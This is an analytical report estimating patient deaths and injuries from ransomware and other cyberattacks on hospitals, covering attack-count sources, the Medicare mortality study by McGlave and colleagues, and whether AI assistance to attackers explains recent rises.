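# Estimating human harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks on healthcare systems

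## How a cyberattack on a hospital can harm patients, and what has to be estimated

A cyberattack on a hospital is a deliberate intrusion into its computers to steal data, disable the computers, or both. Much of the research on harm to patients concerns ransomware, which is malicious software that locks an organisation's systems until it pays a ransom, often after the attackers have copied its data. Neprash, McGlave, Cross and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, distinguish ransomware from other data breaches by its purpose, which is to disrupt the victim's business so that the victim pays. When an attack disrupts a hospital's care, some patients wait longer or travel further, and some die or suffer injuries that they would otherwise have avoided.

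AI systems can now do part of an attacker's work, which may increase the harm to patients. Estimating this increase requires combining medical evidence on the effects of outages on patients with security evidence on how AI helps attackers.

A cyberattack can disrupt a hospital for hours or for weeks. On 8 November 2026, Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected what local reports call a cyber incident. The next day it went on ambulance diversion (asking ambulances to take patients elsewhere), and a second hospital, Cheshire Medical Center, then asked crews to take its noncritical patients elsewhere too (EMS1, *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another*, 2026). On 10 November, Monadnock could not accept inbound patients and was cancelling outpatient laboratory and radiology appointments (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital faces second day of phone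 and internet outages*, 2026). It missed its own 30 November target for repairs and was still cancelling some elective surgery in the fourth week (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, 2026). The University of New Mexico's health system had a shorter disruption on 26 October 2026, when it diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026).

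### From lost systems to injured patients

Hospital staff use networked computers to read a patient's history, order and receive blood tests, view scans, dispense drugs, watch vital signs and telephone one another. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, found attacks that had disabled each of these functions, as well as anaesthetic machines. After such an attack the hospital enters downtime, the period in which clinical systems are unavailable and staff work on paper. Working on paper is slower and lacks the automatic checks that software makes on a patient's identity or a prescription. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of laboratory practice in Austria, notes that downtime raises risk because manual copying produces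 more mistakes and the checks that would have caught them are off.

The most obvious way a cyberattack can injure patients is by delaying diagnosis. Doctors who suspect a heart attack order a test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. In a social media post included in the review by Straw and colleagues, one clinician reported that troponin results were running four hours late. Surgeons can also lose access to scans, and a spinal surgeon without them risks operating at the wrong level of the spine.

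Missing histories cause drug errors as much as illegible charts do. If staff do not learn of an allergy at admission, they are unlikely to discover it later on the ward, and an older patient with a fracture may be taking a blood thinner that nobody knows about. Some of the better data on drug errors come from an ordinary computer failure. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019), in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions when the clinical system of a London critical care unit went down without warning. They found 26 medication errors and one omitted allergy. Pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts, though not consistently. An error on a chart may not injure the patient, so a count like this cannot be converted into deaths without knowing how often such errors cause harm.

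A patient on a ward can also get worse without anyone noticing, or without anyone being able to fetch help. Central monitors, call alarms, pagers and telephones often share the same network, so an attack can disable them together. During some attacks, nurses handed out bells and whistles so that patients could call them.

Computer failures can also disrupt supplies, most clearly blood, which hospitals usually match, store and release by computer. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records in normal use, one respondent described a blood order that failed in an emergency, so staff gave O-negative blood instead of a fully compatible transfusion. Another reported operations running up to 90 minutes late because the system did not accept the patients' details. Neither case involved an attacker, which suggests that such problems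 come from the outage itself, whatever caused it.

Diverting ambulances puts both the diverted patients and the patients at other hospitals at risk. A heart attack patient taken to a more distant hospital starts treatment later, and the patients already waiting there have to share its staff with the new arrivals.

Cancelled treatment harms patients more slowly. *Are you ready for a cyberattack?*, an account of attacks on radiotherapy centres, describes a group of fewer than ten patients who began treatment two weeks late because staff had to build and test a temporary planning system. Interrupting a course of radiation gives tumour cells time to multiply again. The backlog can outlast the outage by months. After a ransomware attack in New Zealand, the number of patients waiting four months for elective surgery rose by 25%, according to a study that Straw and colleagues cite.

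A cyberattack can harm patients by exposing their private records, even without an outage. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* estimates that ransomware attacks exposed the health information of 42 million patients in the United States between 2016 and 2021. The resulting harm is mostly distress, but some patients have given up psychotherapy for fear that their notes will leak. A full account of injury should include this harm, separately from any count of deaths.

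These paths lead to harm at very different speeds. In stroke, cardiac arrest or major trauma, a delay of minutes to hours can decide the outcome, so any extra deaths should appear in the hospital figures for the same days or weeks. A patient whose cancer is missed because a scan was cancelled may die a year later, long after researchers have stopped counting deaths. Other harm may develop over days, as when a person with diabetes loses access to a glucose sensor at home, becomes critically ill and arrives at a hospital whose laboratory is down. An estimate based on deaths during the outage therefore captures the fast harm reasonably well but misses most of the slow harm.

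### The quantity to be estimated

The expected number of deaths in a year is a product of five terms:

**expected deaths = attempts × probability of success × hospitals disrupted per success × patients exposed per hospital × added risk of death per patient**

Multiplying attempted attacks per year by the share that succeed gives successful attacks per year. Multiplying that by the hospitals affected per successful attack, and then by the patients per hospital, gives the patients exposed per year. Multiplying again by each patient's added risk of death gives the added deaths per year. The calculation for injuries is the same, but uses the added risk of injury.

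Researchers who model AI risk use formulas similar to this one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks by the probability of success and the harm per success. The hospital formula splits harm per success into three parts that can be measured separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) instead splits the number of attacks into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. It measures damage in money, whereas an estimate for hospitals has to count the people harmed.

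Because the terms multiply, modest changes compound. If AI doubled the number of attempts and raised the probability of success by half, expected deaths would triple (2 × 1.5 = 3), even if nothing changed in what happens to patients once the computers fail. Errors also compound, and a tenfold uncertainty in any one term makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of ten.

Using averages in the formula can give the wrong result, because the product of averages equals the average of the products only when the terms are unrelated. They probably are related, because an attack that reaches many hospitals at once may also leave patients with nowhere nearby to go, which raises the risk for each of them. Calculating the harm separately for each type of attack and each group of patients, then adding up the results, avoids this error.

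AI most directly affects the attackers' side of the formula. It could let them make more attempts, succeed more often, or reach more hospitals with one success. Murray and colleagues found that AI uplift, the increase due to attackers' use of AI, came through every factor, and that no single factor dominated across their nine scenarios. Defenders can also use AI, which lowers the probability that an attack succeeds. The number of patients exposed depends on the size of the hospital and the length of the downtime. AI could raise that number if attackers did damage that took longer to repair, while tested backups would lower it. The added risk per patient depends mainly on medicine and preparation. AI does not change how fast brain tissue dies in a stroke, but staff can prepare by practising on paper. Straw and colleagues cite evidence that junior doctors who trained entirely on digital systems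 struggle with the switch.

### Excess deaths, and two ways to state an increase

People die in hospitals even without an attack, so the relevant number is excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected had the attack or outage not happened.

Suppose an outage exposes 1,000 inpatients, of whom 3% would ordinarily die before discharge. If 40 die instead of the expected 30, there are 10 excess deaths. In-hospital mortality, the share of admitted patients who die before discharge, has risen from 3% to 4%, an increase of one percentage point in absolute terms and 33% in relative terms. The formula uses the absolute increase, and entering 33% as the added risk would give 330 excess deaths instead of 10. A relative increase must first be multiplied by the baseline mortality. Among healthier patients with an ordinary mortality of 0.3%, the same 33% increase would mean one extra death per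 1,000.

Published results give both absolute and relative increases, and the same finding can look very different in each. *Hacked to Pieces?*, a working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay on American hospitals and their Medicare patients, estimated that in-hospital mortality rose by 0.77 percentage points, or 20.7%. That is about eight extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The later published version has replaced these estimates.

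Data from one hospital can rarely show whether an attack increased deaths. In the example, 30 deaths were expected, and chance alone would typically move the total by about five in either direction (one standard deviation), so 40 deaths could be due to the attack or to chance. Even if the attack caused all ten extra deaths, no one could tell which ten of the 40 patients would have lived without it. Researchers have to pool data from many attacks to distinguish an excess from chance variation.

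The estimate also depends on when counting stops. If a frail patient who would have gone home and died there a few days later instead dies in hospital during the outage, in-hospital mortality rises, but 30-day mortality, which counts deaths wherever they occur, stays the same.

### What would have happened anyway

The example assumed that 30 patients would have died even without the attack. After a real attack, nobody can observe that number, because the same weeks cannot be repeated with the hospital's computers working. This counterfactual problem is harder here than in most of medicine because no one can run a trial that assigns hospitals to be attacked and, as Straw and colleagues note, studies of real attacks have no unexposed control group in the strict sense.

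To estimate how patients would have fared without the attack, researchers can look at the same hospital's recent past, but seasons and epidemics also affect outcomes. They can also look at other hospitals over the same weeks, but those may treat different patients. Difference-in-differences combines the two by comparing the change at attacked hospitals with the change over the same period at unaffected ones. For example, mortality among 1,000 patients at an attacked hospital might rise by one percentage point, or ten deaths. If mortality at the comparison hospitals rose from 3% to 3.4% because of influenza, the attack would account for the remaining 0.6 of a percentage point, or six deaths.

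Even then, it is hard to choose comparison hospitals. The nearest ones look most similar to the attacked hospital, but they take in its diverted patients, so the attack affects them too. McGlave and colleagues therefore used hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's referral region, the area that shares its specialist care. They also found that the share of inpatients admitted for heart attack, stroke or sepsis fell by 11.6% in the first week of an attack. A hospital that sends its sickest patients elsewhere can report a lower death rate during an attack, and a comparison that ignored this change in patients would make the attack appear to have saved lives.

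Incident reports do not solve the problem. Staff normally file them on the computers that the attack has disabled, and some have said they kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs, so a low count of reported injuries is weak evidence that few occurred.

Estimating AI's contribution requires a second counterfactual in addition to the medical one, because criminals attacked hospitals before they had capable AI and would continue to do so without it. Anterola and colleagues therefore define AI-enabled harm as the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Counting every death in an attack where the attackers used AI would overstate AI's contribution, since some of those attacks would have succeeded anyway.

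### Why less care need not mean more deaths

Health economists have a serious reason to doubt that the added risk per patient is above zero. A large literature documents overtreatment in hospitals, meaning care that costs money without improving health, and McGlave and colleagues concluded from it that the expected effect of an attack on patients was "ambiguous". One study they cite found that heart patients admitted during national cardiology meetings, when less senior physicians were on duty, were less likely to receive intensive treatment, and their mortality did not change. If much hospital care does not improve health, an outage that cancels some of it might cause few deaths, and cancelling a risky operation might even prevent one.

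Other results in the same literature point the other way. Nursing strikes were associated with a large increase in deaths and readmissions, and mortality was lower during weeks of unannounced inspections, when staff were presumably taking more care.

An outage is more like a strike than like a doctor choosing to treat less intensively. The doctor can leave out the care that seems least useful, but an outage stops necessary and unnecessary scans alike. It also makes the care that continues riskier, even if the amount stays the same, because staff may have to give a drug without seeing the patient's allergies. The economists' doubt is therefore reasonable for postponed elective procedures and for the many attacks that barely interrupt care, but it has very little force for stroke.

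Researchers therefore have to measure whether an attack raises or lowers patients' risk, rather than assume it. The published version of the Medicare study found that in-hospital mortality rose by 34 to 38% in relative terms among patients already in hospital when an attack began, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

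## How often hospitals are attacked, and what the counts miss

The United States has no official register of cyberattacks that interrupt hospital care. Hospitals must report breaches of patients' records, and the HHS Office for Civil Rights, the US health department's privacy regulator, publishes those reports online. Each entry lists the organisation, the number of people affected and a broad cause such as "Hacking/IT Incident", but not whether the attackers used ransomware or whether the hospital had to cancel care. Christian Dameff, who studies hospital cyberattacks at the University of California San Diego, said in August 2026 that researchers were "flying blind" without better data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

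### The THREAT database

The fullest attempt to fill the gap is the Tracking Healthcare Ransomware Events and Traits (THREAT) database, which Neprash and colleagues built to cover 2016 to 2021. They began with a commercial feed from HackNotice, a company that monitors news sites, public breach registers and the criminal forums where attackers advertise stolen data. They selected the American healthcare providers from its list of breached organisations, and included clinics, dentists and pharmacies as well as hospitals. They then searched press releases, letters to patients, and local and trade news for information on each provider. They counted a breach as a ransomware attack only if one of these sources mentioned ransomware or gave another clear sign of it.

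They then matched the attacks by hand to the health department's register, which lists breaches affecting at least 500 people, to find how many patients' records each attack had exposed. They also used the news and press releases to determine whether an attack had disrupted care, for instance by forcing a hospital to cancel surgery or divert ambulances. Where they could, they measured the disruption from the day of the attack to the day the organisation fully restored its operations.

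The database lists 374 attacks from 2016 to 2021, and the annual number rose from 43 to 91 over that period. More than half hit clinics, and only 82 involved a hospital. McGlave and colleagues linked the database to Medicare records and counted 74 attacks affecting 163 hospitals. Their count of attacks is probably lower because they left out specialist hospitals. Over the six years, an average of about 12 attacks a year affected about 27 hospitals, or 0.6% of the country's roughly 4,500 general hospitals.

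Neprash and colleagues had no data on failed attacks. Their totals therefore depend on both the number of attempts and the probability of success, the first two terms of the formula for expected deaths, and nobody can separate the two using these data. If AI led to many more attempts but better defences stopped most of them, the count might not change.

### Attacks that stop care

Neprash and colleagues found public evidence of disrupted care in 166 of the 374 attacks, or 44%. Most of these involved computer downtime, while only 38 delayed or cancelled scheduled care and 16 led to ambulance diversion. Attacks on hospitals disrupted care more often than attacks on other providers. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of attacks on hospitals affected care in some way. Disruptions lasted 16 days on average, but the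 duration was known for only 99 attacks.

Two severe attacks in early 2026 disrupted hospitals for a week or more. The Belgian hospital AZ Monica shut down all its systems in January and was still running at half capacity a week later (Comparitech, *2025 ransomware roundup healthcare*, 2026). The University of Mississippi Medical Center was attacked on 19 February and did not reopen its clinics until 2 March (Comparitech, *Ransomware roundup*, 2026).

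Many published totals mix attacks that disrupt care with pure data theft. CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), a count by a US intelligence centre, includes any event in which criminals encrypt or steal data and then demand payment. If criminals steal a hospital's files and demand payment but every ward keeps working, the attack counts the same as the one on AZ Monica, which disrupted care.

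Attacks on suppliers can disrupt hospitals that were not themselves attacked. The American Hospital Association (2026) gives the 2024 attack on the payments company Change Healthcare as an example. That attack would add nothing to a count of attacked hospitals, although it accounts for 190 million people's records in the breach register (American Hospital Association, 2025).

### Which hospitals were attacked

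The 163 attacked hospitals differed systematically from other hospitals. Their average net operating revenue was $361 million, compared with $222 million for the others. About 24% were major trauma centres, compared with 13% of the others, and 69% had an obstetric unit, compared with 47%. Only 26% were rural, compared with 49%. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals* found no difference between the two groups in the sophistication of their computer systems.

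Criminals may have chosen hospitals that could pay, or larger hospitals may have been easier to break into. Data on successful attacks alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The differences are also less certain than they look, because the comparison treats hospitals as independent cases, though one attack on a chain can add many at once.

The hospitals attacked so far were larger than average, so multiplying their number by the patients at an average American hospital would understate how many people those attacks exposed. The added risk per patient may also differ at other hospitals, since the deaths that researchers have studied occurred mostly at larger, urban ones. If AI made attacks cheap enough for criminals to target small rural hospitals, each attack would expose fewer patients, but those patients might have to travel further for care, and the hospital would have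 fewer technical staff to restore its systems.

### Counts since 2021

The published THREAT figures end in 2021, and later counts measure different things. Jiang, Ross and Bai (2025), in *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems*, searched breach reports filed with the health department for signs of ransomware, including those from insurers and claims processors. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints that victims file online. Comparitech, a technology website, counts both attacks that victims have acknowledged and attacks that ransomware groups claim on their own sites. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, counts several kinds of incident, and Paubox (2026) quotes its totals.

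| Source | What it counts | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | US breach reports involving ransomware | 222 | 61 (to October) | – | – |
| FBI | US ransomware complaints, health sector | – | 238 | 460 | – |
| Comparitech | Attacks on care providers worldwide | – | 437 | 445 | 247 |
| CTIIC | Attacks on healthcare and emergency services worldwide | – | 432 | – | – |
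| Health-ISAC, in Paubox | Health-sector incidents | – | – | 590 | 402 |

The FBI's 2024 figure comes from HIPAA Journal (2025), and Comparitech's figure for 2026 from Diaz (2026), in *Healthcare ransomware attacks up 14%*.

Jiang and colleagues count more than twice as many attacks in 2021 as THREAT does. They cover more kinds of organisation, and one attack on a supplier can lead several of its customers to file reports. Their count then falls to 165 in 2023 and 61 in the first ten months of 2024, but attacks may not have become rarer. Federal investigators had not yet closed the recent cases, so Jiang and colleagues had to rely largely on web searches, and victims now disclose less. According to another Paubox (2026) article, the share of American breach notices that gave a cause fell from 100% in 2020 to 24% in the first half of 2026. Any count based on finding the word "ransomware" in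 public descriptions will shrink as the descriptions get vaguer.

The number of healthcare data breaches of all kinds has changed little. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, counted 270 in the first half of 2025 and 281 in the first half of 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches climb to 281 in 1st half of 2026* (2026).

Yearly counts for European countries are small, so a difference of a few attacks can look like a trend. Comparitech recorded 12 attacks on care providers in the United Kingdom in 2025, the same as in 2024. Over the same period, its count fell from 17 to 11 in Germany and rose from 4 to 10 in France.

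The clearest change is that attackers increasingly target healthcare businesses, such as billing firms and technology vendors. In the first nine months of 2025, Comparitech's count of attacks on American care providers fell by 8%, while attacks on healthcare businesses rose by 51%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare ransomware attacks shift from hospitals to vendors* (2025). Worldwide, attacks on such businesses rose by nearly 35% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous half-year, and attacks on providers rose by 3%. More hospitals could therefore suffer disruption through their suppliers even if the number of hospitals attacked stays level.

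### How the gaps bias an estimate

Attacks are most likely to go uncounted when they are small or the victim paid quickly. Groups that post stolen data to pressure victims have little reason to list one that has paid, as Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) points out. The official register is also incomplete, since 84 of THREAT's 374 attacks never appeared in it. If the missing attacks are milder than the known ones, estimates based only on known attacks overstate the average harm per attack and understate the total.

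Correcting only one of these errors can make the estimate worse. Suppose 100 known attacks cause an average of two deaths each, and 100 unknown attacks cause an average of 0.2. The true total is 220 deaths. Counting only the known attacks gives 200, which is close. Doubling the number of attacks to allow for under-reporting, but keeping two deaths per attack, gives 400.

Secrecy also hides some severe attacks. Hospitals have reputations to protect, and federal guidance lets them avoid reporting a ransomware attack if they can show a low probability that it exposed patients' records. Many describe attacks vaguely in public. Neprash and colleagues left out events that the sources called only a "cyberattack" or "malware", so an outage like the one at Monadnock Community Hospital would not have counted until someone mentioned ransomware. Such omissions lower the estimate of total harm, and can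 slightly lower the measured harm per attack, because a hospital that kept its attack secret may end up in the comparison group. Both figures are also biased downwards when an attack is known but its disruption is not, because a damaging attack then looks harmless.

Including data theft, by contrast, raises the total, so applying a death rate from severe outages to every reported attack would greatly overstate the deaths. In THREAT, 22% of attacks involved a hospital, and about three-quarters of those disrupted care. If the same shares applied to the FBI's 460 complaints, about 75 would be disruptive attacks involving hospitals. This estimate is rough because the FBI's health sector includes more than care providers and many victims never contact the FBI. Some counts also include unconfirmed attacks. Victims had acknowledged only 155 of the 445 attacks that Comparitech counted in 2025, and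 CTIIC warns that criminals' sites "often inflate" the numbers. Averaging harm over false claims and data-only thefts makes the harm per attack look too low.

Attacks on hospital chains can make estimates of total harm too low or too high. The 74 hospital attacks in THREAT reached an average of 2.2 hospitals each, so multiplying the harm at one hospital by the number of attacks would miss more than half of the total. But if researchers mark every hospital in a chain as attacked when some kept their computers running, the average harm per hospital will be too low. Counting breach reports can make the total too high, because several reports may describe a single attack. These errors matter more than they used to because the share of attacks affecting more than one facility rose from 42% in 2016 to 77% in 2021.

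Very little is known about attacks on hospitals in poorer countries. Comparitech counted 445 attacks, 292 of them in the United States. CTIIC counted attacks across all industries, and only 4% of those outside the United States were in Africa. Criminals may prefer richer victims, but many countries also lack laws that would make attacks public. CTIIC also records each victim under the country of its headquarters, so an attack on a foreign-owned clinic can be missing from the count for the country where it happened. Unreported attacks make the worldwide total too low. The lack of data from poorer countries could make estimates of harm per attack either too high or too low, since a hospital that works mostly on paper loses less in an outage, while one with no other hospital nearby may have nowhere to send its patients.

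### Whether AI explains the rise

In Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest* (2026), John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, cites the FBI's 460 complaints and writes that the situation is getting worse as attackers begin to use AI. The FBI's figure did rise by 93% in a year, but Comparitech's count of attacks on American care providers fell by 1% over the same year.

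The FBI's figures for other industries also make AI an unlikely explanation for most of the jump. AI tools that help criminals break into hospitals should also help them break into factories and law firms, but ransomware complaints from all victims rose by only 14%, from 3,156 to 3,611, and those from critical manufacturing rose by 38%. AI could explain the difference only if it had helped attackers far more against healthcare than against other industries.

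A change in reporting or classification fits these figures better. The FBI sorts some victims into 16 critical sectors, including healthcare. Those sectors accounted for almost half of ransomware complaints in 2024, according to Vicens in *Complaints about ransomware attacks on US infrastructure rise 9%, FBI says*. In 2025 their share was 59%, and complaints from all other victims fell slightly. Criminals may have targeted critical sectors more, or the FBI may have assigned more victims to them. Healthcare organisations may also have become more willing to file complaints. In 2024 they reported more than 700 breaches to the health department but only 206 to the FBI, so a modest change in how often they report to the FBI could have changed its count substantially.

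The evidence of a rise in 2026 is somewhat stronger. Comparitech counted 247 attacks on care providers in the first half of the year, 17% more than the 211 in its report on the first half of 2025. Health-ISAC counted 402 incidents in six months, well over half of its 590 for all of 2025. However, BriefGlance's *Healthcare Under Siege* (2026) gives Health-ISAC's 2025 total for ransomware alone as 455, so some of the growth may be in other kinds of incident.

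Increases of this size may have causes other than AI. CTIIC's worldwide count for all industries rose by 77% in 2023 but by only 15% in 2024, when police operations disrupted LockBit, one of the largest ransomware groups. Criminals then regrouped under new names, and the FBI identified 63 new ransomware variants in 2025. An estimate of AI's effect would have to separate that effect from changes like these.

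It is hard to tell from victims' reports whether attackers used AI. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI, but a hospital usually sees the locked files and the ransom note, not the attackers' tools. The low number is therefore weak evidence that AI played little part. A steady number of attacks also does not rule out that AI is helping attackers, since the number might have fallen without it.

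## Deaths among patients in attacked hospitals

To estimate deaths from a count of attacks, researchers need to know how much an attack raises a patient's risk of dying. Few have measured this across many hospitals. Straw and colleagues could not combine the 59 studies in their review into one estimate, because some reported survival rates, others counted cancelled appointments, and others collected first-hand accounts. Most of what researchers know about mortality in attacked hospitals therefore comes from one study of Medicare patients by McGlave and colleagues. They released it as a working paper in 2023, and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published a revised version with larger estimates in February 2026.

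McGlave and colleagues linked the 74 hospital attacks in the THREAT database to claims from Medicare, the American public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. They used claims from traditional "fee-for-service" Medicare, which hospitals send to the government for each stay and which record the patient's diagnosis and whether the patient left alive. Hospitals file these claims to get paid, so the data do not depend on anyone's willingness to report harm.

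### How the comparison works

To see how many patients the hospitals treated, McGlave and colleagues used an event study. This method lines up attacks that happened on different dates, so that week 0 is always the week in which the hospital discovered the attack. They followed attacked and comparison hospitals from five weeks before the attack until about five weeks after it began, using this equation:

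**outcome(h, t) = α(h) + γ(t) + η(τ) + δ(τ) × attacked(h) + error**

Here *h* is a hospital, *t* is a calendar week and *τ* is the number of weeks since the attack. The term α(h) removes lasting differences between hospitals, such as size. The term γ(t) removes effects shared by all hospitals in the same calendar week, such as a national wave of Covid-19, and η(τ) removes changes that attacked and comparison hospitals shared in a given week around the attack. The term δ(τ) is the remaining gap between attacked and comparison hospitals τ weeks after the attack, relative to the gap in the week before the attack.

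For deaths they used difference-in-differences, with one record for each hospital stay:

**died = hospital + date + β₁ × exposed + β₂ × attacked + β₃ × (exposed × attacked) + patient characteristics + error**

"Died" equals 1 if the patient died in hospital and 0 otherwise. "Exposed" equals 1 if the patient was in hospital on the day the attack came to light, and 0 if the patient had arrived in the previous five weeks and the stay had already ended. "Attacked" equals 1 at attacked hospitals and 0 at comparison hospitals. The same date divides patients at the comparison hospitals, which were not attacked, into exposed and unexposed groups. The effect of the attack is β₃.

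Figures in the published appendix show why the equation includes both differences. Before adjusting for patients' characteristics, McGlave and colleagues found that exposed patients were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die than unexposed ones at comparison hospitals, where no attack had taken place, and about 4.0 points more likely at attacked hospitals. The gap at comparison hospitals exists because patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. The extra 1.2 points at attacked hospitals is the estimated effect of the attack.

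Patients already in hospital when the attack began give the clearest evidence of its effect on deaths, because the attack could not have influenced who was admitted. Diverting patients to other hospitals changes the mix of those who arrive later, so it is hard to tell whether a change in their death rate reflects worse care or different patients.

Transfers can distort the death count even among patients already in hospital. If a hospital struggling after an attack transfers a patient who later dies, the death is not counted there, so transfers of very sick patients would make the attack look less deadly than it was.

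McGlave and colleagues ran every comparison twice, once with hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's referral region, and once with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later. Later victims probably resemble current victims more closely, but most attacks came in 2020 and 2021, so hospitals attacked near the end of the period have hardly any later victims to be compared with.

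Both versions assume that criminals did not happen to strike just as patients were getting sicker. McGlave and colleagues checked whether a hospital's patient numbers, revenue or mortality in one week predicted the week of the year in which it was attacked, and found no consistent link. But this check could miss such a pattern. If criminals always struck when a hospital's patients were unusually sick, but those weeks were spread evenly over the year, the check would still show no link.

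When the researchers adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and diagnosis, the estimate rose slightly, from 1.18 to 1.27 points compared with hospitals in the same state and from 1.36 to 1.40 points compared with later victims. This is more reassuring, because the adjustment should have shrunk the estimate if attacked hospitals had held unusually frail patients on the day of the attack.

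### Fewer patients, more deaths

Hospitals treated 17 to 24% fewer patients in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the published abstract reprinted by Marginal Revolution. The working paper reports that ambulance arrivals fell by 26% and outpatient imaging revenue fell by 44%. The drop in admissions came entirely from unplanned admissions, which suggests that diverting patients elsewhere reduced admissions more than cancelling surgery did.

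A study of other data, by the economists Rahi Abouk and David Powell, also found that emergency visits and admissions fell after attacks, and took up to eight weeks to recover. It covered eight disruptive attacks on 15 Californian hospitals between 2014 and 2020 (Gotkine, 2024, *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware*). The fall looks similar at rural and urban hospitals. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*, which uses the same national data as the Medicare study, found that admissions fell by 14.7% at rural hospitals and 16.9% at urban ones in the first week.

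The number of clinicians at work did not change during attacks, according to the working paper. Because there were fewer patients, each clinician had fewer people to look after. If deaths rose anyway, crowding is an unlikely cause, and the loss of computers is a more likely one. However, each patient takes more time when staff work on paper, which weakens this inference.

Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by an estimated 1.27 percentage points compared with matched hospitals in the same state, and by 1.40 points compared with hospitals attacked later, according to the published estimates. That is 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Average mortality was about 3.7%, so these estimates correspond to the 34 to 38% relative increase reported in the abstract.

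The relative increase in mortality is easy to misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that hospitalised patients had "a 38% higher risk of death during a ransomware attack", but this is the higher of the two estimates and applies only to people who were already in hospital. The percentage is also calculated from an average mortality of 3.7%, which includes healthier patients who had already left. Patients still in hospital on a given day face a higher risk even without an attack. Given the 2.8-point gap at comparison hospitals, these patients' ordinary mortality was probably around 6%, which would make their relative increase nearer 20%. The formula for expected deaths avoids this problem because it uses the absolute increase.

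Multiplying the added risk by the number of exposed patients gives a death toll. Risky Biz News' *Ransomware attacks increase hospital mortality rates* reports that, when the working paper came out, the researchers estimated that ransomware had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Dividing those totals by the working paper's estimates of added risk implies that about 5,450 Medicare patients were in the attacked hospitals when the attacks began. Multiplying that number of patients by the published estimates of added risk gives 69 to 76 deaths.

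This is about one death per attack, and fewer than one for every two attacked hospitals. Each hospital had about 33 of these patients in its beds on the day of the attack, far too few for excess deaths to be detectable in its own data.

The range of 69 to 76 deaths understates the uncertainty because it reflects only the choice between two sets of comparison hospitals. Allowing for chance variation, the published estimates are compatible with about 20 to 125 deaths.

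The total also leaves out patients who arrived after the attack began. In the working paper, in-hospital mortality among patients admitted during the first week rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points, a relative increase of 13 to 15%. If the attacks caused that rise, it would add a few dozen deaths. McGlave and colleagues are cautious about this result because the patient mix changed, which could bias it in either direction. Fewer heart attack, stroke and sepsis patients were admitted, so the true effect of the outage could be larger. But a hospital that turns away mild cases and keeps patients too sick to move would show higher mortality even if its care were no worse. The researchers adjust for diagnosis and other recorded characteristics, but claims data contain little information about how ill a patient was on arrival.

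### How much the choice of comparison matters

The estimates changed considerably between the working paper and the published version, even though both cover the same years and use the same database of attacks. The table shows how much in-hospital mortality rose among patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the standard errors in each version.

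| Version and attacks | Comparison hospitals | Increase (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, all attacks | Same state | 0.77 | −0.05 to 1.59 | 21% |
| Working paper, all attacks | Attacked later | 1.23 | 0.31 to 2.15 | 36% |
| Working paper, 31 severe attacks | Same state | 1.28 | 0.24 to 2.32 | 36% |
| Working paper, 31 severe attacks | Attacked later | 1.87 | 0.67 to 3.07 | 55% |
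| Published, all attacks | Same state, matched | 1.27 | 0.41 to 2.13 | 34% |
| Published, all attacks | Attacked later | 1.40 | 0.52 to 2.28 | 38% |
| Published, without two large attacks | Same state, matched | 1.15 | −0.03 to 2.33 | 30% |
| Published, without two large attacks | Attacked later | 1.26 | 0.14 to 2.38 | 35% |

The working paper's main estimate, an increase of 0.77 points, was statistically weak. Its P value was 0.07, meaning that if attacks had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. Researchers usually require less than 5%. A comparison with hospitals that were attacked later gave an estimate of 1.23 points, with a P value well below 0.05.

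The same-state comparison changed the most on publication. The working paper had used all general hospitals in the state outside the attacked hospital's referral region. The published version uses a smaller set of hospitals that resemble the attacked ones more closely, which cut the number of hospital stays in the analysis from 1.7 million to about 278,000. The estimate rose from 0.77 to 1.27 points, and its standard error hardly changed, so the result became statistically significant because the estimate was larger.

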